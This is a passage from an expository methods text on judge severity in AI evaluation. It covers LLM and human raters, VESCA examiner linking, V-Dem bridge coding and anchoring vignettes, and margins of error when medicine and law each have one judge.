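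Severity had much clearer effects on decisions about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but failing scores from one severe model. Subtracting the model's average bias, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%. The corrected model therefore still disagreed with the human scores on 26% of the essays. Those scores came from online practice platforms and contain errors, so these figures measure disagreement with an imperfect reference.

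Subtracting a constant falls short partly because severity can depend on quality. On two of the four English essay sets, the models were relatively harsher with strong essays than with weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. If a judge of AI systems were relatively harsher with strong systems, the difference between a strong and a weak system would look too small, even with perfectly balanced assignment.

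Switching to a newer version of a judge model is a common way to unbalance assignment by accident. The audit compared successive versions of the models and found that severity changed in all five comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. A developer who scored last year's system with the older version and this year's with the newer one would have one judge per system, as in the third row of the table above, and might mistake the change of judge for a decline in quality. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

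### Fixing the scale before estimating severity

Measuring a judge's severity only against the other judges in the data misses any bias they all share. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) avoided this problem by fixing the scale with human ratings before estimating any language model's severity.

Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They first fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings alone, which placed each comment on a scale of hatefulness and gave each question a difficulty.

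Nine language models then answered the same questions about 70 comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. The second analysis fixed the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, so only the models' severities and the thresholds could vary. A low severity now meant that a model rated the same comments as more hateful than people did, not just more hateful than the other models did.

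As with DICES, a severe rater here is one who is less likely to flag a comment. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged hatefulness more readily. The estimates ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the answer that indicated more hatefulness, out of two neighboring answers, were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's. Comparing the models only with one another would have shown this difference but not that all nine were more lenient than the median person.

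The choice of scale mattered less for ranking comments. Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' answers to 5,990 comments, and its ranking correlated at 0.92 with that of the human scale. The two scales differed more on the most serious questions, where the models needed stronger evidence than people did to label a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For example, 75% of the human raters labeled one comment about violence against disabled people a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the models.

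A model's overall severity is therefore only an average. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments less readily than predicted on the most serious questions. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, differing significantly from the model's usual level in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than usual. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four models flagged hatefulness significantly less readily.

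High agreement did not guarantee that the models used the answer scale sensibly. When they rated whether a comment called for violence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order. In DICES, "unsure" had similarly failed to work as a middle answer. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend merging answers whose thresholds are out of order before using the scale.

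The human scale is a reference point, but it does not prove which comments are truly hateful. It reflects the people who rated the comments, and a different population might have set it elsewhere. Its advantage is that it stays the same when an evaluator adds or replaces a language model, so the severity of new and old models can be compared directly.

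## Linking judges who never score the same cases

Sachdeva and Boudol could measure the severity of nine language models because all nine had rated the same comments. A physician and a lawyer who each rate only responses in their own field have none in common, so an evaluator who wants to compare their severity has to create some overlap. Medical schools do this by having separate groups of examiners mark the same recordings. A project that measures democracy asks some of its experts to rate a second country and gives most of its experts the same invented cases. An evaluator of AI models could also have an LLM judge score the responses in both fields.

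### Shared recordings in clinical examinations

Large medical schools run several circuits of the same clinical examination at once, each with its own students and examiners, so low marks on one circuit could come from weak students or strict examiners. Peter Yeates and colleagues at Keele University developed a method called video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA) to tell these two causes apart.

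The school films a few student volunteers at every station during the real examination. Examiners mark their own students in person and also mark a few recordings from their station. Examiners at the same station on the other circuits mark the same recordings. Analysts then fit a many-facet Rasch model to the live and recorded marks together, with terms for the student, the station and the group of examiners. Because the shared recordings put all the groups on one scale, the analysts can adjust every student's average, including those of students who weren't filmed.

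In *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021) tried this with 113 third-year students, 12 stations and eight groups of examiners. Of the 96 examiners, 73 agreed to mark four recordings each. For students of the same ability, the strictest group would have given an average of 18.6 out of 27 per station and the most lenient 20.5. That gap of 1.9 points is larger than the standard deviation of the students' average scores (1.43).

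Adjustment changed the scores of 40% of the students by at least half a standard deviation. It would have changed one student's result with a pass mark of 16.0, and 18 results (16%) with a pass mark of 18.7, where many more students scored near that mark.

The method requires examiners to be about as strict with a recording as they are in person. Some examiners had marked the same performance both ways, and their marks differed by 0.16 points on average. The confidence interval ran from −1.52 to 1.85, so this check could have missed a difference of a point or more. However, a difference that affected every group equally would cancel out when the analysts compared the groups.

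### Two hospitals, one examination

In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 126 students at two hospitals 37 miles apart. The hospitals differed by 1.3% of the maximum score, while the strictest and most lenient of the eight examiner groups differed by 6.9%. Raw averages would have been misleading, because the group that gave the lowest marks was the second most lenient after adjustment. The model estimated that its students were weaker.

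Only one student's result changed, from pass to fail, because nearly everyone was well above the pass mark. Ranks changed much more, with about 27% of the students moving by at least a tenth of the ranking and one falling 44 places.

These adjustments are less trustworthy than the earlier ones because examiners marked only 47% of the recordings they could have marked, and none at one station. The strictest and most lenient groups both worked at the hospital with the lower participation rate (31%, against 63% at the other), so the wide spread there may be partly estimation error. The link is also based only on examiners who volunteered, but the adjustment applies to students marked by the other examiners too.

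Examiners seem more likely to take part if they can do so during the examination. In the 2021 study, 90% took part when the school left gaps in the examination for them to watch recordings on a tablet, compared with 63% of those invited to do it online afterward. People evaluating AI models can avoid low participation by mixing the shared responses into each expert's paid work.

### How stable and accurate the adjustments are

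*Determining the influence of different linking patterns* reanalyzed the 2021 data with some of the marks removed, then correlated the new adjustments with the original ones.

| Data used for the link | Median correlation with the original adjustments |
|---|---|
| 3 recordings per examiner | 0.93 |
| 2 recordings | 0.85 |
| 1 recording | 0.52 |
| 60% of examiners (4 recordings each) | 0.95 |
| 50% of examiners | 0.78 |

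The correlations are inflated because each reduced data set is part of the full one. A stricter test used two of the recordings for one analysis and the other two for a second. The two sets of adjustments correlated at only 0.41 to 0.62, depending on how the recordings were paired. If adjustments are roughly normal and centered on zero, a correlation of 0.6 means that about three in ten students would have their scores raised under one pair of recordings and lowered under the other.

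Nobody knows the true ability of real students, so a field study cannot show whether adjusted marks are more accurate. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, therefore simulated examinations with known abilities, using values estimated from the 2021 data. In the standard version, 48 examiners in four groups marked 60 students from two schools at 12 stations, and 80% of the examiners marked four recordings each. When one school had stricter examiners, it also had more able students, so the schools' raw averages were about equal despite these differences. Yeates and McCray ran each version 1,000 times.

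| Difference in strictness between schools (% of scale) | Average error before adjustment | Average error after adjustment | Students whose marks became more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 points | 0.59 points | 49% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 92% |

The adjusted marks are equally accurate in every row because adjustment removes the difference between the schools, whatever its size. But adjustment also adds some error, so it makes the marks more accurate only when the difference is large.

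The added error follows from the simulation's settings. Individual examiners' severities had a standard deviation of 1.40 points, so the average severity of a group of 12 varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.40/√12, or 0.40. The analysts estimated each group's severity from about 38 recorded marks, each with a random error of 2.35 points, so the estimate had a standard error of 2.35/√38, or 0.38. When the schools were equally strict, adjustment therefore replaced one error with another of nearly the same size. Even with eight recordings and every examiner taking part, it reduced the average error by only 6%.

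The same figures suggest that the field studies overestimate how far apart the groups were. If eight groups were drawn from one pool of examiners, the gap between the most and least severe would average about 1.6 points in the estimates but just over 1 point in true severity. The 1.9-point gap in the 2021 study is not much more than chance and estimation error would produce.

With 18 stations and no difference between the schools, adjustment increased the average error by 42%. This is hard to explain, because more stations should have made the link stronger. Yeates and McCray suggest that the unadjusted marks were already more accurate with 18 stations, but that doesn't explain why the adjusted marks were less accurate than with 12.

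They advise schools to use adjusted marks only if the recordings show a difference of around 10% to 20% of the scale. For smaller differences, they would train the examiners and keep the original marks. As an example of a large difference, they cite a practice examination at four British medical schools in which the examiners' average standards differed by up to 16.3%.

### What VESCA could link in an AI evaluation

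VESCA would help a developer whose models have been scored by different members of the same profession. If one physician scores last year's model and another scores this year's, both could also score the same 20 medical responses, since both are qualified to judge them. Comparing their scores on those responses would show which physician is stricter.

VESCA does not link examiners across different fields, even within medicine. Examiners mark only recordings from the station where they worked, so someone who assesses stitching never marks an interview with a patient. If marks for stitching are low everywhere, the task may be hard or its examiners may be strict, and the recordings cannot show which. This matters less to the school because every student goes through every station. In an AI evaluation, medicine and law are like two stations, but the evaluator wants to measure the difference between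 them.

Linking a physician with a lawyer in this way would require both to score the same responses, and few responses suit both. Conversations about consent to treatment or medical confidentiality might work, but the physician could judge only the clinical advice and the lawyer only the legal advice, so they would be scoring different things under the same heading.

Two judges from different fields could both score whether a response is clear or tells the user to see a professional. Comparing those scores would put the judges' severity on one scale for clarity or referral, but not necessarily for accuracy. The language examiners and psychiatrists described earlier were often strict on one criterion and lenient on another, and a lawyer who is lenient about clumsy wording may be strict about a wrong deadline.

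### Experts who rate a second country

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has a problem closer to that of the physician and the lawyer. More than 5,000 experts have rated countries on matters that nobody can simply look up, such as freedom from political killings by the state, which they score from 0 to 4. About five experts rate each country, and most rate only that one. Their scores show which expert on Norway is strictest, but not whether experts on Norway are stricter than experts on Cambodia.

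*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to link experts who rate different countries. In bridge coding, an expert rates a second country over the same long period as the first. About 600 experts have done this, rating an average of 2.5 countries each. In lateral coding, an expert rates several other countries at a single date, usually January 2012. About 350 experts have done this, rating an average of 5.5 countries each. V-Dem considers bridges especially useful when the two countries have had very different histories, because the expert then uses more of the scale, which gives more information about where that expert sets the threshold for each score.

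Even this network does not fully solve the problem, according to Coppedge and colleagues. Some lateral coders also saw a country quite differently from the experts who had rated it over many years, so the country's estimated score jumped in the year they covered. V-Dem now uses lateral scores only to learn how experts apply the scale, and leaves them out when it estimates the country's score.

For an AI evaluation, the bridge would be a third person qualified in both fields, such as a physician who also practices law. This person would score some of the physician's medical responses and some of the lawyer's legal ones:

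difference in severity = (bridge judge − lawyer, on legal responses) − (bridge judge − physician, on medical responses)

Each bracket is a difference between average scores on shared responses, and a positive result means that the lawyer is stricter than the physician. Neither has to score responses outside their own field. Because the estimate uses four averages instead of two, it is less precise than a direct comparison. With 20 shared responses in each field and noise of 0.8 points per score, the standard error is √(4 × 0.64/20), or 0.36 points, compared with 0.25 if both could score the same 20 responses.

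How much a bridge judge helps depends on how much judges differ in severity. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the unadjusted comparison has a standard error of 0.71 from severity alone, and adjusting with the bridge judge's scores halves it. If the standard deviation is 0.3, as in the clinical examinations, the unadjusted standard error is only 0.42, and the bridge judge would have to score at least 15 responses in each field before adjustment helped.

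The calculation also assumes that the bridge judge is equally strict in both fields. Any difference biases the result, and scoring more responses does not reduce that bias. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether V-Dem experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings. The only consistent predictor was country of origin, and experts rating their own country were harsher. If professions are similar, a physician who later trained in law might be harder on medical advice than on legal advice. However, the V-Dem finding compares different people, and local experts may be harsher because they know more about their country's failings.

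Lateral coding would be a poor choice here because the physician would have to score a few legal responses, or the lawyer a few medical ones, and neither is competent to do so. A physician who overlooks a false citation would give a bad legal answer a high score, and the analyst would mistake ignorance of the law for leniency.

### A model with separate thresholds for every expert

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how the project combines the scores. Let z be a country's true level of, say, freedom from political killings. Expert r perceives it with some error, and gives a score of k if the perceived level falls between two personal thresholds, τ_r,k−1 and τ_r,k. (Here the subscript names the score below each threshold, not the one above it.) The probability of that score is

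P(score = k) = F((τ_r,k − z)/σ_r) − F((τ_r,k−1 − z)/σ_r)

F is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ_r is the typical size of the expert's errors. Suppose z is 1.0 and two experts each have a σ_r of 1. One gives the top score to anything they perceive as above 0.5, while the other requires a perceived value above 1.5. The lenient expert has a 69% chance of giving the country the top score, and the severe expert has a 31% chance.

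This model resembles the many-facet Rasch model with separate thresholds for each judge, but it also allows judges to differ in reliability and gives more weight to those with smaller errors.

Because links between countries are sparse, Pemstein and colleagues add prior distributions, which are assumptions about what is likely before the data come in. They assume that an expert's thresholds are close to the average for experts on the same country, and that each country's average is close to the world average. Information from a bridge coder then also helps estimate the thresholds of experts on the same country who rated no other. The researchers describe this as a compromise between allowing differences of any size and assuming there are none, as expert surveys usually do.

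They also use each country's raw average, weighted by the experts' confidence, as the starting point for its estimated level. This corrected an error in an earlier version, which started every country at the middle of the scale. That version rated the Netherlands as less free from political killings in 2013–2014 than in the years before, even though 2013–2014 was the only period in which all the experts agreed that the country was free from them.

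The drawback is that the estimates stay close to the raw averages when links are missing. Depending on the question, one to three countries have no connection to the rest, so the model cannot correct for unusually strict or lenient experts there. Likewise, if a physician and a lawyer scored no responses in common, the model would return an estimate close to the raw gap between medicine and law, which a reader might mistake for an adjusted result.

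When experts are linked, models with expert-specific thresholds can do better than averages. *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021) simulated experts who differed in how they used the scale and how reliable they were. As in the VESCA simulation, adjustment helped only when judges differed a lot. The models then recovered the true values better than a version of the plain average, which performed about as well as the models when the differences were small. Marquardt and Pemstein both helped build the V-Dem model, but they also tested the methods on data that followed rival models' assumptions.

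### Anchoring vignettes

Few experts know two distant countries well enough to score both, so since 2015–2016 V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that every expert can score. Each vignette gives enough detail to answer one question, without naming a place or a year. A vignette about political killings might say that they happen occasionally and that the country's leaders do not usually approve them. Every expert reads the same information, so differences in their scores should reflect how they use the scale.

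The first batch of 116 vignettes covered 31 questions and went to 599 experts from 94 countries. Vignettes now cover nearly all the questions, but experts can decline them and usually see them for only a random fifth of the questions in their surveys. The model treats each vignette much like another country. The main difference is that the writers aim each vignette at the boundary between two scores, so the model starts with a rough estimate of its level.

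Vignettes measure severity correctly only if judges apply the same standards to vignettes as to real cases, and if all judges understand each vignette in the same way. Survey researchers call the first assumption response consistency and the second vignette equivalence.

V-Dem's experience casts some doubt on response consistency. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may use different thresholds for different countries. If so, the expert may also use different thresholds for an imaginary country than for real ones.

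V-Dem's historians rate countries before 1900 and also from 1900 to about 1920, years that experts on the modern period rate too. Many historians score these shared years more favorably, probably because they compare them with the less democratic nineteenth century. The historians also have to score several hundred vignettes, but V-Dem still shifts their scores by the average gap in the shared years when it sets the model's starting points. This shows that the vignettes were not enough to put the two groups on one scale. It does not prove that historians apply different standards to vignettes, because Pemstein and colleagues say they need the correction due to sparse historical data.

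Experts put some vignettes in different orders, which is evidence against vignette equivalence. If one expert thinks Country A is freer than Country B and another thinks the reverse, they may have read at least one description differently, although carelessness or two very similar cases could have the same effect. After each round, V-Dem looks for questions where this happens often and writes new vignettes. In 2018 it replaced about 20% of the vignettes. This check would miss a vignette that all experts rank in the same place but that one group reads as describing a worse situation.

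Neither observation tests the assumptions directly. Someone evaluating an AI model could test response consistency within a profession by having several physicians score the same vignettes and the same real responses. If the physicians who are strict on the vignettes are not the ones who are strict on the responses, the vignettes are of little use for adjusting scores.

A vignette for a physician and a lawyer would describe a response instead of reproducing it. It might read, "The chatbot's main advice was correct. It left out an exception that affects about one user in fifty, and it did not suggest seeing a professional." Both are competent to score this because it states the faults. An evaluator could write a dozen such vignettes, ranging from excellent to dangerous responses, and mix them in with the real responses.

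A lawyer may give low scores because they notice errors that colleagues miss, or because they deduct more for the errors everyone notices. Because vignettes state the faults, they can detect only the second kind of strictness. An evaluator would probably not want to correct for the first kind if the errors are real, but vignettes also cannot reveal a judge who is lenient because they miss errors.

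The wording may also undermine vignette equivalence. A physician who reads about a missing exception may imagine a dangerous drug interaction, while a lawyer imagines a deadline that can be extended, so they would give different scores even if they were equally strict. Stating the consequences ("the user would lose about a week but suffer no lasting harm") would make their interpretations more similar. But adding such detail also makes the vignette less like the responses the experts normally score.

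### An LLM judge as the link

An LLM judge could serve as the bridge judge, scoring all the responses while the physician and the lawyer each score only those in their own field. The two experts would not need to score any of the same responses, and the LLM judge costs little to run, so the number of responses it shares with each expert is no longer a constraint. The formula for a bridge judge still applies, with the same weakness. If the LLM judge is more lenient in law than in medicine, that whole difference is carried into the comparison between the two experts.

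Casabianca and colleagues found that automated scorers were a poor link even within essay scoring. Results from mathematics suggest that links between fields may be worse.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human experts on proofs in ten branches of university mathematics. Five AI models attempted 272 problems. Forty-eight experts, each assigned problems in their own areas, scored the proofs from 0 to 1, with two experts on each problem where possible. Seven LLM judges scored the same proofs.

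The LLM judges' severity varied across the branches. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 points higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 points higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 points lower than the experts, and Grok 4 0.15 points lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that omit standard steps, while some LLM judges require those steps. In combinatorics, LLM judges seem to reward proofs that look rigorous but contain errors.

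A judge whose overall results are close to the experts' can still be a bad link. DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to that of the experts (72.2%, against 67.7%), but its bias ranged from 0.20 points too high in its most lenient branch to 0.14 too low in complex analysis. If it were used to link experts in those two branches, the estimated difference in their severity would be off by 0.34 points. That equals about 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, twice the gap between Model A's scores in medicine and law.

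These biases are ambiguous in the same way as the physician's and the lawyer's scores. Different experts scored each branch, so an LLM judge may look lenient in combinatorics partly because the experts there were strict. The experts' strictness cannot explain why the LLM judges differed from one another, since Gonzalez and colleagues compared all seven with the same expert scores. GPT-5.2 Pro scored close to the experts in more branches than any other judge did, so some LLM judges would make better links than others.

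Part of the bias may also come from the quality of the proofs. A lenient judge can give a faulty proof too much credit but cannot raise a perfect proof above 1. Such a judge will look most lenient in the branches where models make the most mistakes, even if it applies the same standard everywhere. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%. The LLM judge in *FUSE* showed a similar pattern, with a larger offset on unsafe items than on safe ones.

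This would be a serious fault in a link between medicine and law. Suppose a model is worse at law and the LLM judge misses many of its legal errors. The LLM judge's scores would be similar in both fields, while the lawyer's would be lower than the physician's. The analyst would conclude that the lawyer was strict and raise the legal scores, which would hide much of the model's weakness in law.

More detailed instructions may not help much. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter, course-specific rubric, its correlation with the experts changed only from 0.69 to 0.67. Stronger models have appeared since this test, so the measured sizes of the biases are probably out of date, and an evaluator would need to measure them again for any new judge.

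Differences between fields can also remain after an overall correction. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, compared four LLMs' ratings of 7,083 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with those of human reviewers. They rescaled each LLM's ratings to match the reviewers' overall mean and standard deviation, and still found differences between research areas. These areas all belong to one discipline, and medicine and law are much further apart. As in QEDBench, some of the remaining differences may come from the human reviewers, who usually work within their own areas.

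Qin and colleagues also show why close agreement on average is weak evidence for a link. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided reduced its average gap with the reviewers from 1.46 points to 0.20 on a ten-point scale, but its rank correlation with them rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. The instructions lowered its ratings without making it much better at telling strong papers from weak ones.

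The gap between LLM and human ratings also varied with features of the text. After adjustment for other characteristics, all four LLMs rated papers with many formulas lower relative to the reviewers than papers with few. Legal and medical responses also differ in features such as length and how often they cite sources, so an LLM judge could favor one field for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

With an LLM judge, the physician and the lawyer don't have to score anything outside their competence, but the LLM has to be competent in both fields and equally strict in each. To check that, the evaluator would need a standard that already holds across both fields, such as scores from a person qualified in both.

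## Adjusting a comparison between domains that have one judge each

An evaluator who has one physician, one lawyer and nobody qualified in both fields can still draw some conclusions without collecting more scores. The evaluator can compare models within each domain, widen the margin of error on comparisons between domains, or calculate how large a difference in the judges' severity would explain the result. Firmer conclusions need new data, such as both judges' scores for the same responses or scores for work by human professionals.

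### Comparing models within each domain

In the running example, Model B scores 0.2 points lower than Model A in medicine and 0.6 points lower in law, and neither difference depends on how strict the judge is. In logits, the differences are about 0.30 and 0.66, so Model A's odds of getting the higher of two neighboring scores are about 1.35 times Model B's in medicine and 1.9 times in law.

The table also gives 95% margins of error, based on an assumed 100 responses per model in each domain and an assumed standard deviation of 1 point for individual scores.

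| Model B's deficit | Medicine | Law | Law minus medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| In points | 0.20 ± 0.28 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 0.40 ± 0.39 |
| In logits | 0.30 ± 0.42 | 0.66 ± 0.31 | 0.36 ± 0.52 |

The scores support the claim that Model B is worse than Model A in law. Model B is probably worse in medicine too, but the margin of error includes zero. In the last column, Model B's deficit is significantly larger in law when measured in points, though only barely, and the difference is not significant in logits. The physician's averages are near the top of the scale, where a point corresponds to more logits, so the same random error in points becomes a larger error in logits. An evaluator should not claim that Model B has a special weakness in law, because that claim depends on the choice of unit.

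If both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator can narrow these margins without collecting more scores by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and averaging the differences. This removes the effect of hard prompts, which lower both models' scores. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 across prompts, the margin for each deficit falls from 0.28 to 0.20 points.

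These comparisons follow the advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of ten governments' AI bodies. The guide advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders throughout, so that they compare the outputs and not how graders judged them. It covers automated grading and leaves out assessments that need domain experts, but the same reasoning applies to them. A comparison between medicine and law breaks the rule because each domain has a different grader.

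### Adding severity to the margin of error

A developer may still need to compare domains, for instance to decide whether a model should answer legal questions at all. Suppose a physician passes 85% of 500 medical responses and a lawyer passes 70% of 500 legal responses. If the analyst treats the verdicts as independent and ignores any difference in severity between the judges, the 95% margin of error for this 15-point gap is about ±5 points.

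The analyst can add the likely effect of severity by borrowing its variance from a similar study. The best match for yes-or-no verdicts is HealthBench, where Borgohain and Mariathas estimated a variance of 0.0043 between physicians and a residual variance of 0.1477. With the error formula from the earlier proof, the calculation is

variance of the gap = 2 × (0.0043 + 0.1477/500) = 0.0092

The standard error is the square root of this variance, or 9.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±19 points. The model's true deficit in law could therefore be as large as 34 points, or the model could be up to 4 points better at law.

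Severity becomes the larger source of error after about 34 verdicts per judge (0.1477/0.0043). Even with unlimited verdicts, the margin would still be ±18 points. Dividing the same 500 verdicts among more judges reduces the margin much more.

| Judges per domain | Verdicts per judge | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | ±19 points |
| 2 | 250 | ±14 |
| 5 | 100 | ±9 |
| 10 | 50 | ±7 |

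With five judges per domain, a 15-point gap would be statistically significant. The evaluator would not need more verdicts, but would have to recruit and train eight more experts.

Medical researchers do the same calculation when they randomize whole classrooms or hospitals instead of individuals. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the required sample:

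design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people in each cluster, and this ICC is the share of variance that lies between clusters, so a high value is bad. It typically ranges from 0.01 to 0.10 in health professions education. If we treat each judge's verdicts as a cluster, the HealthBench variances give an ICC of 0.028. With 500 verdicts per judge, the design effect is 15, so 500 verdicts from one physician are worth about as much as 33 verdicts from 33 different physicians.

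### What the borrowed variance assumes

Trial researchers also have established ways to borrow a variance. Under the systematic review protocol *Psychosocial interventions for preventing PTSD in children exposed to war*, if a trial does not report its ICC and its researchers cannot supply one, the reviewers will take a value from the studies that best match the trial's outcome measures and type of cluster. If none fits, they will test a range of values. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* combines a Bayesian model of the ICC with experts' knowledge.

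By the first standard, HealthBench is a good match for physicians who give yes-or-no verdicts on chatbots and a poor one for lawyers. Within medicine, Borgohain and Mariathas found no significant difference in disagreement between any two of 26 specialties. That makes it a little safer to apply their figures to a new medical specialty, although disagreement is not the same as severity. There is no comparable evidence for law.

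The margin depends heavily on which study supplies the estimate of rater variance. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), trained raters scored how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. The variance was 0.871 between responses, 0.145 between raters and 0.391 residual, so raters accounted for about 10% of the total. If judges accounted for the same share in the physician and lawyer example, 500 verdicts from one judge would provide less information than 10 from different judges, and the margin would be ±35 points instead of ±19. Only three raters took part, so their variance is a rough estimate, but it shows that the margin could be wider than ±19 points.

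The ±19 margin also assumes that the physician and the lawyer come from one population of judges, with the same average severity and spread. If the evaluator's uncertainty about the average difference in severity between the professions has a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin grows from ±19 to ±21 points with one judge per domain and from ±9 to ±14 with five. Adding more physicians and lawyers cannot reduce it below about ±10.

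The ±19 margin leaves out any difference in difficulty between the medical and legal criteria. If each domain had its own ten criteria, and their difficulty varied as much as in HealthBench, the margin would rise to ±24. Verdicts on different criteria for the same response tend to be correlated, so ten verdicts on each of 50 responses contain less information than one verdict on each of 500.

A statistical model can combine all these sources of error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for such models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, partly because the models show how much of the variance comes from each source. With one judge per domain, though, the analyst still has to borrow a value for the variance between judges and say where it came from.

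The ±5 margin is correct for a claim about only these two judges. The evaluator can be confident that this lawyer passes a smaller share of legal responses than this physician passes of medical ones. The wider margin applies to claims about what other lawyers and physicians would conclude. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same point about panels of LLM judges. Researchers who want to know only how one panel scores can treat it as fixed and leave out the variance between judges, as long as they say so.

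### How much severity would erase the finding

Since a borrowed variance may be wrong, the evaluator should also report how large a difference in severity would explain the whole result, a figure that doesn't depend on that variance. In the running example, the lawyer would have to be 0.7 points stricter than the physician (about 0.9 logits) to explain Model A's gap between the domains, and 1.1 points stricter (about 1.3 logits) to explain Model B's.

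The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen lawyer is stricter than a randomly chosen physician by at least the required amount, for two values of σ_J, the standard deviation of judges' severity. The lower value is typical of clinical examinations, and the higher one allows for judges with less training.

| Finding | Severity gap that erases it | Chance if σ_J = 0.3 | Chance if σ_J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
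| Model A is worse in law | 0.7 points | 5% | 16% |
| Model B is worse in law | 1.1 points | 0.5% | 6% |

The finding about Model B is clearly more robust. However, the percentages are not the probability that the finding is false, which also depends on how likely a real difference between the domains was before anyone scored the responses. The percentages assume that the two professions are equally strict on average.

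A smaller severity gap is enough to make the finding uncertain. The margin from sampling alone is ±0.28 points, so if the lawyer were 0.42 points stricter, Model A's remaining deficit would no longer be statistically significant. Two of the three psychiatrists described earlier differed by more than this, averaging 0.88 points apart, not counting the harm scales.

The lawyer may also be more lenient than the physician, in which case the model's real deficit in law is larger than the difference in scores. A developer deciding whether to release a legal chatbot should give this possibility as much weight as the possibility that the lawyer is more severe.

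### Having both judges score the same responses

If both judges can competently assess some of the same responses, the evaluator can measure the difference in severity directly. Suppose that the physician and the lawyer each judge 100 common responses in addition to the 500 in their own field. Subtracting one judge's pass rate on the common responses from the other's estimates the difference in severity, and its error adds to the sampling error in the two domains:

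variance of the adjusted gap = 2 × 0.1477/100 + 2 × 0.1477/500 = 0.0035

The margin is therefore at most about ±12 points, compared with ±19 without the common responses. It is probably smaller, because the part of the residual variance due to response quality cancels when both judges score the same responses. In the earlier analysis of HealthBench, the remaining residual variance was about 0.106, which gives a margin of ±10 points.

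With only a few common responses, subtracting part of the estimated difference in severity works better than subtracting all of it. The best fraction is

fraction = 2σ_J² / (2σ_J² + 2σ_ε²/m)

where σ_J² is the borrowed severity variance (0.0043), σ_ε² is the noise in a verdict (0.106), and m is the number of common responses. With 25 common responses, the fraction is about one-half. If the lawyer passes 12 points fewer of them than the physician does, the analyst should raise the legal pass rate by about 6 points, not 12.

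| Common responses | Fraction to subtract | Margin after full adjustment | Margin after partial adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | ±19 points | ±14 points |
| 50 | 67% | ±14 | ±11 |
| 100 | 80% | ±10 | ±9 |
| 200 | 89% | ±8 | ±8 |

Partial adjustment reintroduces the assumption that the judges come from one population, because it pulls the estimated difference toward zero. If the evaluator suspects that lawyers are generally stricter than physicians, full adjustment is safer, with at least 100 responses that both judges scored.

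The cost depends mostly on how long each response takes to judge. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI models on professional work, experts took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work, which would cost $86 at typical wages. At that rate, having two judges each review the same 100 items would cost about $17,000. If judging a chatbot's reply takes five minutes, the 200 reviews would cost about $800.

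The main obstacle to calibrating judges on a common set of responses is often expertise, not money. MacKay and colleagues warn that this calibration "would not work well" if the material goes beyond what any one judge knows. Few responses fall within the expertise of both a physician and a lawyer. The method is more practical for neighboring fields, such as cardiology and emergency medicine, or employment law and contract law. For distant fields, anchoring vignettes are a possible substitute, though they have the weaknesses described earlier.

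A check within each domain can limit how much of a difference in scores could be due to severity. For *ProfBench*, where experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, Wang and colleagues had two more experts in the same field re-mark 1,127 verdicts, about 15% of the total. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912, which for yes-or-no verdicts means that two experts disagreed on at most about 4.4% of them. Two experts' pass rates can't differ by more than their disagreement rate, so steady differences in severity averaged at most about 4.4 percentage points. By comparison, two randomly chosen HealthBench physicians differ by about 7 points on average.

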